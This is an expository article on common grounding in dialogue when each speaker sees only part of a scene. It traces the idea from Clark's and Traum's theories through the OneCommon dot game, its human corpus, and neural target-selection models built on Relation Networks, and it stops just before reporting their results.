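# Common grounding in dialogue when each speaker sees only part of the scene

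## What common ground is, and what changes when each speaker sees only part of the scene

Common ground is the information that people in a conversation share and believe they share. Common grounding is the process of building it. A speaker says something, looks for signs that the listener has understood, and repairs any misunderstanding. Philosophers and psychologists have studied common ground and grounding since the 1960s, and people who build dialogue systems have borrowed their ideas. Grounding is harder when each speaker sees only part of a scene and neither knows which part the other can see.

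Suppose that Ruth and Omar sit at separate computers. Each has a few grey dots on the screen. Both screens show pieces of one larger pattern, and the pieces overlap, though nobody has told the players where. To win, they must click on the same dot, and they can talk only by typing. Ruth types that she has just one dark dot. Omar looks, finds that he has just one dark dot as well, and says so. They click, and they lose. Ruth's dot lies outside Omar's piece of the pattern, and Omar has clicked on a different one. Neither of them typed anything false, and the conversation gave no sign of trouble. (The game is close to OneCommon, which Takuma Udagawa and Akiko Aizawa built in 2019.)

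### Sharing a belief, and believing that it is shared

Herbert Clark's *Common Ground* (2025) defines common ground as what a set of people know, believe, perceive or assume and also believe that they share. If Ken and Maggy each expect a meeting at the British Museum at noon, their beliefs match, but the meeting is not yet common ground. Each must also believe that they both expect it, that they both believe that they both expect it, and so on.

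The idea of common ground comes from philosophy. In his 1969 book *Convention*, David Lewis defined common knowledge using a "basis", such as an agreement spoken aloud. Both people must know that the agreement took place, and it must make clear to each of them that the other knows of it and what they have agreed. Robert Stalnaker applied the idea to conversation in 1978. In his account, speakers take certain propositions for granted as common ground, and an assertion adds its content to them unless somebody rejects it.

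Common ground requires many levels of beliefs about beliefs, because a reference can fail at any of them. Clark and Marshall show this in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, a chapter from 1981, with a series of stories about a cinema called the Roxy. Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that *A Day at the Races* is on that night. Later Ann alone sees a corrected edition, which lists *Monkey Business* instead. If she now asks Bob whether he has seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight", he will think of the wrong film. So Ann must know that Bob knows about the correction. In the next story she knows this because she has found his red pen mark around the new title, but Bob has no idea that she has seen the later edition, so he will suppose that she means *A Day at the Races*. Each time Clark and Marshall add a condition to prevent the failure, they can tell a more complicated story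 in which the reference fails one level higher.

That leaves a paradox, since nobody can check infinitely many conditions in the second or two it takes to say "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight". People could check only the first few levels, but Clark counts 30 separate propositions in the first four levels for two people, and over 11,000 for a guide with nine tourists. It is more plausible that people rely on a basis in Lewis's sense. Under Clark and Marshall's copresence heuristics, if two people look at an object together, or one has just mentioned it to the other, that single event supports every level at once.

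Two people at one table can establish common ground about the dot with almost no effort, because each can see the dot and see the other looking at it. Ruth and Omar can rely only on what they type, so they have to do this through their messages instead.

### Presenting and accepting

Saying something does not automatically make it common ground. Suppose Ann tells Bob "She's leaving". Bob may not hear her, or may hear "She's sleeping". He may think she means Diane when she means Connie, or that Connie is leaving her husband when she is leaving her job. Clark and Schaefer (1989), who give this example in *Contributing to Discourse*, criticize earlier theories for assuming that an utterance enters common ground by default, either always or whenever nobody complains. They argue that people also look for positive evidence of understanding.

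*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) divides a contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person puts forward an utterance for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other person gives evidence of having understood it, and the first person takes that evidence as enough. In a recorded example, a man they call Alan asks Barbara "do you and your husband have a j- car". Barbara answers "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara says "no". Her first reply shows that she caught the beginning of the question but was unsure of the end, which his "yeah" confirms. Alan has succeeded in asking his question only when she starts to answer and he lets her answer stand as an answer to what he meant. Everything between his question and her "no" belongs to the acceptance phase.

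How much evidence of understanding speakers need depends on the purpose of the conversation. Clark and Schaefer and Clark and Brennan state the grounding criterion as the speakers' mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". An air traffic controller needs more evidence than someone chatting in a checkout queue. The computer scientist David Traum, in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, cites a proof that no number of acknowledgements can guarantee perfect mutual belief when messages may get lost.

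Clark and Schaefer rank the evidence a listener can give, roughly from weakest to strongest. The right-hand column applies their ranking to Ruth's dark dot.

| Evidence | What the listener does | What Omar might do |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Goes on listening without any sign of trouble | Waits for more |
| Relevant next contribution | Takes the conversation a step further | "Shall we pick it?" |
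| Acknowledgement | Nods, or says "uh huh" or "yeah" | "Yes, I see it" |
| Demonstration | Shows what he has understood, for instance by paraphrase | "The one at the far left, darker than all the rest?" |
| Display | Repeats the words exactly | "Just one dark dot" |

The ranking also explains why speakers don't go on accepting each other's utterances forever. Omar's "yes" is an utterance that Ruth has to accept, and Omar has to accept her acceptance in turn. Clark and Schaefer propose that each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before, so the chain soon ends when someone just continues the conversation. In one of their recordings, it takes three steps. A speaker reads out a book number, "F six two"; the listener repeats it, the speaker says "yes", and the listener says thank you.

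Traum doubts the order, and the dots example supports him. A verbatim repetition proves that Omar has read Ruth's words but not which dot he has in mind, whereas a paraphrase that adds a detail might expose the mistake. Traum also asks how one can tell whether a listener who just moves on has accepted an utterance or missed it. He suggests checking whether the listener's next utterance would have made sense without the previous one. A short answer to a question would not, so it is good evidence that the listener took the question in, but a remark that would have made sense anyway is weak evidence at best.

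An answer can also reveal a misunderstanding that a nod would have hidden. In another of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, one speaker asks who "evaluates" a property, and the other names the building society's surveyor. The first speaker meant the person who sets the selling price and, having heard the answer, can correct the misunderstanding at once.

Grounding also depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan note that a listener can time a spoken "okay" precisely without interrupting anyone, but that the same word takes more effort in typed chat, where precise timing is hard. Researchers commonly run dialogue games for people and computers over typed chat, so these dialogues have fewer of the small signals people use in ordinary talk to show they understand.

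### Twelve tangrams, six times over

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, proposed that speaker and listener try to minimise their combined effort, from the first attempt at a reference until both accept it. They called this the principle of least collaborative effort. In older theories of reference, the speaker composes the shortest phrase that will pick out the object and delivers it whole. The principle explains why speakers often offer phrases they doubt, which those theories treat as sloppiness. When time is short, or when a speaker cannot know what the listener will recognise, it takes less effort to try a phrase and let the listener help.

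They tested the idea on eight pairs of Stanford students. An opaque screen separated the two members of each pair, and both had the same 12 tangram figures, black silhouettes with no obvious names. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had them in a random order. The director had to get the matcher to put her cards into the target order, and the two could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, and the experimenters shuffled the cards between rounds.

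Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in round one and 8 in round six. The number of turns a director took over each figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", then as "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone as if checking, and finally as "the ice skater". The simplest kind of exchange, in which the director names a figure and the matcher says okay, made up 18 percent of placements in the first round and 84 percent in the last. Pairs placed only 2 percent of the figures wrongly.

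Descriptions get shorter partly because fewer figures remain as the cards run out, so directors need fewer words to tell them apart. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs could separate this effect from that of common ground because the cards ran out in the same way in every round. In round one, directors' descriptions shrank by 4.6 words with each successive position in the array; in round six, they shrank by only 0.4. If the shrinking pool of figures were the only cause, the decrease should have been the same in both rounds. By round six, the pairs seem to have been relying mostly on what they had already agreed on. This fits an earlier finding by Krauss and Weinheimer that people shortened their descriptions over time only if their listeners could talk back. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested only eight pairs of undergraduates, but the effects were large.

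Partners could agree on how to refer to a figure without seeing it in the same way. One pair never found a description that suited both of them, so they settled for "your monk" and "my machine-gun", which worked perfectly well.

Lexical entrainment is the tendency of partners to converge on the same words for the same object. A conceptual pact is the temporary shared way of seeing the object that the words express. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (LVLMs are large vision-language models, which take in images as well as text), Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trace both terms to Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark in 1996 and distinguish pacts from conventions. English speakers know the word "skater" by convention, but "the ice skater" refers to this particular black shape only for the two people who agreed on it.

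### Different views and sliding scales

The tangram players had a great advantage because they held identical sets of figures and both knew it. If a description failed, they needed only a better one, because the right card was certainly on the other side of the screen.

In a partially observable context, each speaker sees only part of the scene and doesn't know which part the other sees, so neither can be certain that the other sees what they are describing. A referring expression, meaning a phrase that picks something out, can now fail because its referent, the thing it picks out, is missing from the listener's view. If nothing else fits the phrase, the listener can say so, and the speaker learns something about where the listener's view ends. It is worse when something else does fit, because the listener honestly reports finding it and both carry on. Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022),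 in *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, a survey of tasks and models, call this a false agreement, in which the partners wrongly believe they have coordinated.

The theory above allows for this misunderstanding. The grounding criterion concerns what the speakers mutually believe, and Ruth and Omar both believe that they mean the same dot, so as far as they can tell they have met it. Minimizing collaborative effort then works against them, because neither has any reason to spend another turn on a matter that looks settled. Their potential common ground is whatever both could share given what they see, which here is the dots in the overlap between their views. Their established common ground is what the conversation has confirmed that they share. Ruth and Omar have potential common ground but have not established any, though they think they have.

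A continuous context adds a separate difficulty. A card is either the king of hearts or it isn't, so if Ruth had that card in view, Omar would either see it too or not. Shade, size and position vary by degrees, so "dark", "small" and "near the middle" have no sharp boundaries, and people apply them by comparison with whatever else they can see. Fried and colleagues give the example of a game with three colour patches, in which even "plain blue" may change its meaning depending on the other two. Both players in that game see the same three patches, so they at least make the same comparison.

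When speakers have different views, a vague word like "dark" can pick out a different dot for each of them. Suppose shade runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and Ruth sees dots with shades 20, 45 and 80 while Omar sees 45, 80 and 90. When Ruth mentions the dark dot, she means the 20. Omar cannot see it, so he takes her to mean the 45, the darkest of his three. Ruth can see the 45 too, but would not call it dark because she also sees the 20. Vague words also make it harder to notice that a referent is missing. If Omar finds only a medium grey dot, he cannot tell whether Ruth's dot is absent from his view or she uses "dark" more loosely than he does. If he answers "no", Ruth will find it just as hard to tell why.

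The remedy is more evidence of the informative kind, such as a neighbouring dot, a rough position or a question. Asking "Is there anything paler just above it?" takes one turn and would probably have saved the game. Speakers have to judge when the extra turn is worth taking.

### "Grounding" in artificial intelligence

AI researchers use the word "grounding" in other senses too. In the survey by Fried and colleagues, grounded language is language tied to something outside the text, such as an image, a set of colour patches or a room that an agent moves through. A model that finds the dark dot in a picture when somebody types "the dark dot" does this perceptual kind of grounding, with no partner involved. Chatbot developers also call an answer grounded when it rests on documents that the system has looked up. Common grounding, the sense used here, takes two parties and concerns whether they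 have understood each other. A game like Ruth and Omar's requires both perceptual and common grounding, since a player has to link words to dots to find out whether the partner means the same ones, but a model can be good at linking words to dots and still be poor at checking what its partner means.

### Grounding acts, and why neural models took over

The first computational accounts of common grounding tried to model the checking directly. Traum wanted a version of Clark and Schaefer's model that a computer could run during a conversation. Theirs was unsuitable because whether an utterance is a complete presentation can depend on what is said next, and a program has to decide what to do before then. Suppose somebody says "Move the boxcar to Corning". If the partner says "ok" straight away, the utterance was a complete presentation. If the speaker continues with "and load it with oranges"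 and the partner then says "ok", the first utterance was part of a longer presentation.

Traum's solution, which he developed with colleagues from 1992 onwards, replaces the two phases with seven grounding acts that can each be performed by a single utterance: initiate, continue, acknowledge, repair, request a repair, request an acknowledgement, and cancel. Each unit of content has a state, and each act moves the unit to another state. In an exchange from Clark and Schaefer's recordings, one man asks "how much does Norman get off", which initiates a unit that now awaits acknowledgement. The other says "pardon", which requests a repair, and the unit moves to a state in which the first man has to make one. He repeats the question, and the unit again awaits acknowledgement. The second man says "oh", which grounds the unit. At each point, the program can determine from the state what has to happen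 next and who has to do it. The state is only a best guess, and a later repair can reopen a unit that seemed finished. Traum reports that a working dialogue agent used the model directly in the mid-1990s.

He acknowledged that it treats content as either grounded or not, and that the sequence of acts depends on how one divides the talk into utterances. A more serious limit for Ruth and Omar is that the acts record only the status of content, so other parts of the system must handle the content itself. Such a tracker would mark "just one dark dot" as grounded as soon as Omar said yes. To do better, a designer would need one component that recognises the acts and another that maps vague phrases to dots, each with its own rules or hand-labelled examples.

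Neural networks trained on transcripts avoided that labour. Given thousands of recorded games, a network can learn to predict what people type next and which object they finally choose, without anyone labelling the acts or defining "dark". That convenience, and the ability to cope with loose language, probably did more to displace the older approach than any demonstrated skill at common grounding. But no part of a neural model is labelled "grounded", so researchers have to test whether it keeps track of what the players have agreed.

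Researchers still use grounding acts to describe conversations. Zeng and colleagues report that Omar Shaikh and others used them in 2025 to analyse logs of people talking with language models. The models initiated grounding far less often than people did, and early grounding failures predicted poor performance later in the conversation.

### How a neural dialogue model reads a dialogue and a scene

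A neural network works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each word in its vocabulary has a vector, and so does each object in the scene. A dot, for example, might enter as four numbers for its horizontal position, vertical position, size and shade. An encoder is a part of the network that turns such an input into vectors that the rest of the network can use. The network multiplies and adds these numbers using many adjustable weights. Training gradually changes the weights so that the words and choices people produced become more probable.

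Many of these models read a dialogue with a recurrent network, which takes in one word at a time and updates a single vector, its hidden state, after each word. After the last word, the hidden state summarizes everything typed so far. The model can also use it to write, by predicting one word after another.

Attention connects the words to the scene. The network scores each dot by comparing its current hidden state with the dot's vector. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to one, by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three dots become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network averages the dot vectors in these proportions, so the first dot has the most influence on its next step. The model can also use scores computed in a similar way to make its final choice of a dot.

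Large language models and vision-language models use attention instead of a recurrent network, both among words and between words and image. Developers train them on so much text and so many pictures that they can often play a new game from written instructions alone.

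## The OneCommon dot game and how people play it

Ruth and Omar were playing a cut-down version of OneCommon. Udagawa and Aizawa (2019) wanted a very small task in which people would still have to work to establish common ground. *A Natural Language Corpus of Common Grounding under Continuous and Partially-Observable Context* presents the 6,760 conversations they collected between people playing the game.

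### The rules

In OneCommon, two players look at the same flat board of scattered grey dots, each through their own circular window. The windows are the same size, but their centres are slightly apart, so they only partly overlap. Each window shows exactly 7 dots, and 4, 5 or 6 of those appear in both, so the whole board holds 10, 9 or 8 dots. Neither player knows which of their own dots the other can see.

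Each dot has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a size and a shade, all of which vary continuously. The program draws each value uniformly at random from its range, except that no two dots can be too close together.

The players take turns typing messages and may write anything relevant to the game. Each can choose a dot only once. Fried, Chiu and Klein (2021) explain in *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue* that when one player chooses, the other is notified but cannot see which dot it was, and the player who has chosen can no longer send messages. The pair wins only if both choose the same dot.

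Because the two windows have different centres, a dot near the left edge of Ruth's may be near the middle of Omar's, and "on the left" can mislead him. But if one dot is above another and a little darker in Ruth's window, the same is true in Omar's, as long as he can see both.

### Three in a line

Udagawa and Aizawa print one game that takes only four messages. The first player, A, describes three dots in a line that rises to the right, with the largest and darkest in the middle. A knows only that these dots are on A's own screen, so describing three at once is risky. When the players share four dots, three picked at random have only a 4 in 35 chance of all being visible to the partner. The odds are better for three dots close together, because the two views overlap in a single region and neighbouring dots tend to fall inside it together. Such a line is also unlikely to appear by accident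 among B's other dots, so a "yes" would be strong evidence that B sees the same three.

B doesn't see the line. Presumably at least one of the three dots lies outside B's window, but neither player can tell which, and the other two may still be shared. B responds by describing a large, medium grey dot underneath a small, darker one.

A evidently finds a pair like that, and asks whether the larger dot is "slightly to the left". B had not mentioned this, so A must have read it off A's own screen. The question shows B which pair A has in mind, and B can say no. If A were looking at some other pair, the larger dot could just as easily have been to the right. Clark and Schaefer call this kind of evidence demonstration. If A had only said that it saw such a pair, the players would have been relying on a few vague words about size and shade.

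B answers "yes, slightly" and proposes the larger dot. A now knows that B sees a pair with the same sizes, order of shade and lean, and B knows that A is unlikely to have guessed the lean. Neither can be certain, since one board might contain two similar pairs, but the evidence is good enough for a game worth a few cents. A accepts just by clicking, and they win. Their messages never established how many dots they shared, or whether any of A's original three was among them.

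Other games go less smoothly. Udagawa and Aizawa (2019), in *An Annotated Corpus of Reference Resolution for Interpreting Common Grounding*, had people mark which dots each phrase in the successful games referred to. In one of their examples, a player describes three smaller circles almost in a line, and the partner writes "I think I see it" and asks whether the left one is the largest. The marks show a misunderstanding, since the partner's "it" refers to different dots. Later a player describes five larger dots close together, and the partner has three that "could be part of that". The players have then agreed on something, though neither could say exactly what, which doesn't fit well into Traum's model, where content is either grounded or not.

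### How often people win

Udagawa and Aizawa recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Players had 20 seconds to read an example and up to six minutes to play. To discourage guessing, the program blocked choices for the first minute. Each game paid 30 cents, plus 5 cents for a win. In a trial run, many workers ignored the instructions or played the hard boards badly, so the researchers reviewed all the games by hand, rejected the careless ones and sent workers advice on how to play. They kept 6,760 of 6,839 completed games, with over 32,000 messages.

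Pairs won 66 percent of the games with 4 shared dots, 77 percent with 5 and 87 percent with 6. Overall, they won 5,191 games and lost 1,569. In every loss, both players had made a choice but picked different dots. Some of these pairs were probably guessing as time ran out. Others, like Ruth and Omar, must have thought they agreed.

The advice seems to have helped a good deal. Fried, Chiu and Klein report that it was tailored to each worker (one might be told "please ask more clarification questions"). They recruited their own players without coaching, and had to leave out the weaker ones before pairs of people did as well as those in the corpus. For *Symbolic Planning and Code Generation for Grounded Dialogue* (2023), Chiu, Vaduguru and colleagues had pairs of people play 74 new games with 4 shared dots, and the pairs won 67.6 percent. With so few games, the standard error is about 5 points.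 Still, 66 percent looks like a fair figure for people who know the game, and too high for beginners.

### How far silence would get them

The raw win rates are hard to judge without knowing how often two players could win without talking. Udagawa and Aizawa note that the game would be trivial if both players saw everything, since one of them could always type "select the darkest dot". They don't calculate how often that rule would win when the views differ, but the calculation is simple.

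If the players share *s* dots and both click at random, each shared dot gets both clicks with probability 1/7 × 1/7, so the players match with probability *s*/49.

Suppose both players silently click the darkest dot they can see. Each player sees 7 dots, *s* of them shared, so the board has 14 − *s* dots in all. If the darkest dot on the board is shared, both players click it and win. If only one player can see it, that player clicks it and the other cannot, so they lose. Every dot is equally likely to be the darkest, so they win with probability *s*/(14 − *s*).

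| Shared dots | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (full view) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots on the board | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Both click at random | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| Both silently click the darkest dot they see | 40% | 56% | 75% | 100% |
| People who can talk | 66% | 77% | 87% | not played |

The last column shows why the game needs partial views, since two players who see the same seven dots and follow the same rule always win.

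The calculation assumes that a dot's shade is unrelated to its position, which holds because the program picks the two separately. It also assumes that no two dots tie for darkest. *A Linguistic Analysis of Visually Grounded Dialogues Based on Spatial Expressions* (Udagawa, Yamazaki and Aizawa, 2020) gives the range of shades as 150. If shades are whole numbers, two or more of the ten dots will tie for darkest only about 3 percent of the time. People can't distinguish shades that precisely, so those following the rule would do slightly worse than the table shows. The same rule with the largest dot would do much worse, because sizes have a range of only 6 and about half of all boards would have a tie for largest.

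People who talk beat the silent rule by 26 points with four shared dots, 21 with five and 12 with six. At each level, the gain equals a bit under half of the games that the rule would lose. The comparison somewhat understates how much talking helps people, because two strangers who cannot talk have no way to agree on the darkest dot over, say, the most central one. It is the right comparison for a computer player, though, because a model could learn from the corpus to choose dark dots without understanding much of what anyone typed. The simplest neural player that Udagawa and Aizawa tested against a copy of itself beat the rule by only about two points.

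People also favor darker and larger dots, though less strongly. In the corpus, 62.7 percent of choices fell on darker dots and 54.3 percent on larger ones, and players most often chose dots at the extremes. Udagawa and Aizawa call this joint saliency and cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that people can coordinate without communicating by each picking the option that stands out to both. That may be part of the explanation, but a very dark dot is also easier to describe, and we can't separate these explanations using the corpus. Because of this preference, a model can guess a player's choice well above chance without reading the conversation.

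### A game with sharp facts

OneCommon differs from most earlier dialogue games in combining partial views with continuous properties. To see what the continuous properties add, Udagawa and Aizawa compared it with MutualFriends, where the information is just as private but discrete.

In *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, He, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017) gave each of two players a private list of 5 to 12 friends. Each friend has three or four attributes, such as a name, a school, an employer or a preference for mornings. Exactly one friend is on both lists, and the players have five minutes to find out who. They have unlimited attempts but must wait ten seconds between them. Players won over 9,000 of 11,157 games. Researchers still use the task, and in *BEDA* (2025) two language-model agents play it for up to 20 turns.

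People play MutualFriends by elimination. They tend to start with an attribute that has few values, because a message such as "all my friends like morning" lets the partner rule out many friends at once. He and colleagues point out that questions also give hints, since someone who asks whether their partner knows anyone from Columbia probably has Columbia friends.

Neither player can see the other's list, so there is plenty to find out. But "Columbia" means the same school to both, and once they have compared every attribute of one friend, they know whether they have the right person. No amount of comparing gives the same certainty about two grey dots. The failures are different as well. He and colleagues attribute most of theirs to somebody leaving the chat early, while every lost game in the OneCommon corpus ended with two players choosing different dots. (Repeated attempts also help in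 MutualFriends, where a wrong choice costs ten seconds.)

Udagawa and Aizawa found that OneCommon messages average about 12 tokens (words and punctuation marks), against about 5 in MutualFriends. They take this as evidence that continuous properties demand more complex utterances. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because MutualFriends players often sent several short messages in a row, whereas OneCommon players had to alternate. Multiplying message length by number of messages gives conversations of about the same length, roughly 58 tokens in MutualFriends and 59 in OneCommon.

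The trend within OneCommon is better evidence because the rules stay fixed. As the number of shared dots falls from 6 to 4, the average message grows from 11.9 to 12.9 tokens and the average conversation from 4.6 to 5.0 turns. This fits the rising chance that a player who describes one of their dots at random will pick one the partner cannot see, which is 1 in 7 when six dots are shared and 3 in 7 when four are.

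### "Slightly", "black" and "triangle"

The two games differ most clearly in the words people use for degree and doubt. Udagawa and Aizawa read 100 conversations from each corpus, listed such words and counted them in the remaining conversations.

| What the word expresses | Examples | OneCommon, per 100 messages | MutualFriends, per 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | almost, nearly | 3.98 | 0.10 |
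| Exactness or confidence | exactly, definitely | 2.71 | 0.14 |
| Subtlety | slightly, somewhat | 9.37 | 0.01 |
| Extremity | very, really | 9.35 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty | maybe, might | 5.79 | 0.57 |

The total is about 31 per 100 messages in OneCommon and 1 per 100 in MutualFriends. OneCommon's longer messages explain only part of the gap, since its rate per token is still about 13 times higher. The counts are probably low because the lists omit words with other common uses, such as "about", and forms such as "smallish".

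Udagawa and colleagues examined 600 of the successful conversations and measured how far apart two shades were when a player called one lighter or darker than the other. On a scale with a range of 150, the average difference was 29 with a weakening word such as "slightly", 60 with no such word, and 92 with a strong one such as "much", though this last average comes from only 15 cases. A listener who reads "slightly darker" can therefore rule out most of the pairs that plain "darker" would allow.

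Udagawa and Aizawa use the term "pragmatic expressions" for words that take their meaning from whatever else is in view. Players call the darkest dot they can see "black" even if it is grey. In the annotated corpus, the dots that people described with common shade words, including "black", covered wide and overlapping ranges of actual shade. "Triangle" is even looser, because any three dots that are not in a line form one, so a window with seven dots can hold up to 35 triangles. A player who mentions "a triangle" means three dots that make a good one, perhaps nearly equilateral, and the partner has to work out which three would have stood out to the player.

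Words like these can mislead when the windows differ, as "dark" misled Ruth and Omar. Experienced players guard against this by describing a dot in relation to its neighbours, as A and B did. They also qualify their agreement. One player in the corpus answers "Yes, but the small is medium dark, not completely black". The partner can check that reply against the screen and may discover that the two players mean different dots.

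### What so plain a game leaves out

Dots are less lifelike than photographs, but they give a model fewer shortcuts. Udagawa and colleagues cite earlier work on a dataset of referring expressions in which a model could find many of the objects from their category alone, without using the rest of the phrase. Dots have no categories, and because the program draws their properties at random, there are few regularities to exploit. The vocabulary is also small, with 3,761 distinct tokens against 13,478 in MutualFriends, so a model has fewer rare words to handle. Scoring takes no judgement, only a check that both players chose the same dot. Researchers have the exact contents of both windows, so they can review a lost game and see which dots each player could have meant. The conversations and the web application are public in the *OneCommon Corpus* repository, so later researchers could test new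 systems on the same material.

The game leaves out much of ordinary grounding. Each board is new and each game ends with one choice, so players have no later rounds in which to shorten "a person who's ice skating" to "the ice skater". The dots never move, and they have no names or uses, which are often the easiest things to mention about a real object. Players type in strict turns, so they can't interrupt each other or give a well-timed "okay". They also know from the start that their views differ, whereas in daily life people may not suspect it until something goes wrong.

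A win is also weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Two players might have different triangles in mind, agree to take the darkest dot in "the triangle", and win because the same dot happens to be the darkest in both.

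## Predicting the chosen dot with simple and relational encoders

A computer that plays OneCommon has to read messages, write messages and choose a dot, so when it loses, it is hard to tell which of these went wrong. In 2019 Udagawa and Aizawa therefore began with a smaller task, target selection, in which the model does not talk. They gave it one player's window and the complete text of a finished game, and trained it to predict which of the seven dots that player had clicked. The model could not see the other player's window.

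Most conversations settle on a dot that a careful reader can find, so the score measures how well a model connects a phrase like "the middle one" to a dot. The measure is rough because the players prefer dark and large dots.

### What goes into the network

Udagawa and Aizawa scaled each dot's horizontal position, vertical position, size and shade to lie between −1 and 1. Listing these four values for each of the seven dots in turn gives 28 numbers.

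Their simple encoder is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, applied to this list. Each unit in an MLP multiplies each input by a separate weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. The outputs of one layer can be the inputs to the next. The design doesn't indicate that the first four numbers describe one dot and the next four describe another.

The relational encoder adds a Relation Network, which Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind introduced in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*. Its general form is

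RN(*O*) = *f* ( Σ *g*(*o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ) ), with the sum running over all pairs of objects *o*ᵢ and *o*ⱼ in the set *O*.

Here *g* is a small MLP that takes two objects and produces a vector describing how they relate. The network applies *g* with the same weights to every pair and adds up the vectors, and a second MLP, *f*, turns the sum into an answer. Seven dots make 21 pairs, so Udagawa and Aizawa ran *g* 21 times and gave the model the summed vectors along with the flat list.

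Both versions read the conversation with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network that learns how much of its hidden state to keep at each word and how much to overwrite. The encoder is bidirectional, so one GRU reads the words from first to last and another reads them in reverse. A marker before each message shows which player wrote it, and words that occur fewer than ten times share one "unknown" vector.

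A final MLP takes the scene vector and the dialogue vector and produces a probability for each of the seven dots. Udagawa and Aizawa used 80 percent of the data for training, 10 percent for tuning and 10 percent for testing. They wanted a baseline for others to beat, so they gave every component a single layer of 128 units and did hardly any tuning.

### Three in a line, the middle one largest

Suppose Ruth types "I have three in a line, the middle one is largest", Omar finds the same three dots, and she clicks the middle one. Her window might look like this, with invented numbers. Higher numbers mean further right, further up, larger or lighter.

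| Dot | Horizontal | Vertical | Size | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 4 | −0.7 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

Dots 1, 3 and 5 form the line, because the step from dot 1 to dot 3 (0.4 to the right and 0.4 up) is the same as the step from dot 3 to dot 5. Dot 3 is the answer because it is larger than the other two. Guessing a dot that stands out would probably fail here, since the largest dot in the window is dot 2 and the darkest is dot 7.

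The simple encoder receives the positions of these three dots in places 1, 2, 9, 10, 17 and 18 of the list, and their sizes in places 3, 11 and 19. Each place has its own weights. If the dots come in no particular order, the next line in the training data may be dots 2, 4 and 7, and what the network learned about places 1, 9 and 17 does not help. There are 35 ways to pick three dots out of seven and three candidates for the middle one, so the network has to learn 105 versions of the same simple check. It has about 10,800 training examples (two views of each of some 5,400 games), and only some of those mention a line.

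Santoro and colleagues argue that an MLP that sees all *n* objects at once has to learn the same comparison about *n*² times, while a Relation Network learns it once and applies it *n*² times. They tested this on simple pictures of six coloured shapes, with some questions about one shape and others about how shapes relate, such as which shape is furthest from the grey one. An image network followed by an MLP got over 94 percent of the one-shape questions right but levelled off at 63 percent on the relational ones. With a Relation Network in place of the MLP, it scored over 94 percent on both. In another test the input was a list of numbers, much as in OneCommon, giving the colours of ten moving balls and their positions over time. The network had to work out which balls were joined by invisible springs. The Relation Network found every connection in 93 percent of scenes, while an MLP of similar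 size did no better than chance.

In Ruth's window, *g* receives the eight numbers for dots 1 and 3 and can compute that dot 3 lies up and to the right of dot 1 and is 0.7 larger. It still has to learn to subtract, but only once, and all 21 pairs in every game help train it.

### What gets lost in the sum

Summing over the pairs loses the information about which dots are in them. Suppose one of the numbers *g* produces is 1 when one dot of a pair is larger than the other and further up and to the right, and 0 otherwise. In Ruth's window, four pairs qualify (dots 3, 5 and 6 compared with dot 1, and dot 7 compared with dot 4), so this number sums to 4. Four different qualifying pairs would give the same total, so it doesn't show whether dot 3 is in any of them.

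This matters for target selection because the answer is a place in the list. If the program shuffled the seven dots, the correct answer might change from "3" to "6", but a sum over all pairs would stay the same, as Santoro and colleagues intended. In the version with 21 pairs, the sum could change slightly depending on which dot in a pair comes first. The model therefore has to get the chosen dot's place from the flat list, the input that makes relations hard to learn. Alternatively, *g* could encode the two dots' positions in its output so that the sum carries information about them, but the network would have to learn that encoding by itself.

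Recognizing a line raises another difficulty because it takes at least three dots, since any two dots lie on a line. The pairwise distances contain the necessary information. Dots 1 and 3 are 0.57 apart, as are dots 3 and 5, while dots 1 and 5 are 1.13 apart. Allowing for rounding, the two shorter distances add up to the longest, which happens only when three dots are in line. To use this, the network has to identify which three distances belong together, but they have already been added into a total over 21 distances.

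*Multi-layer Relation Networks* (2018) argues that a single Relation Network is unsuited to problems involving more than two objects at a time, and rejects running *g* on triples because the computation grows with the cube of the number of objects. This is a serious objection for images with hundreds of regions, but not for OneCommon, where *g* would run on 35 triples instead of 21 pairs. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) points out that irrelevant pairs may obscure the useful ones. This problem does apply to small scenes, since only three of the 21 pairs in Ruth's window are relevant to her line.

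Santoro and colleagues partly guarded against this by feeding the question into *g* together with the two objects, so that the network could learn to output little for pairs the question didn't concern. The 2019 dot model instead sums the pairs before the conversation comes in, so that one total has to retain information about any relation the players might mention, such as "in a line" or "slightly darker".

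### The results

Udagawa and Aizawa trained each model ten times from different random starting weights. They also trained versions on the scene alone, without the conversation. Each game gives two examples with the same text, one for each player's view, so they made a stricter test set with only one view per game. They made another containing only games that the players had won. They used the best run of each model for these two test sets.

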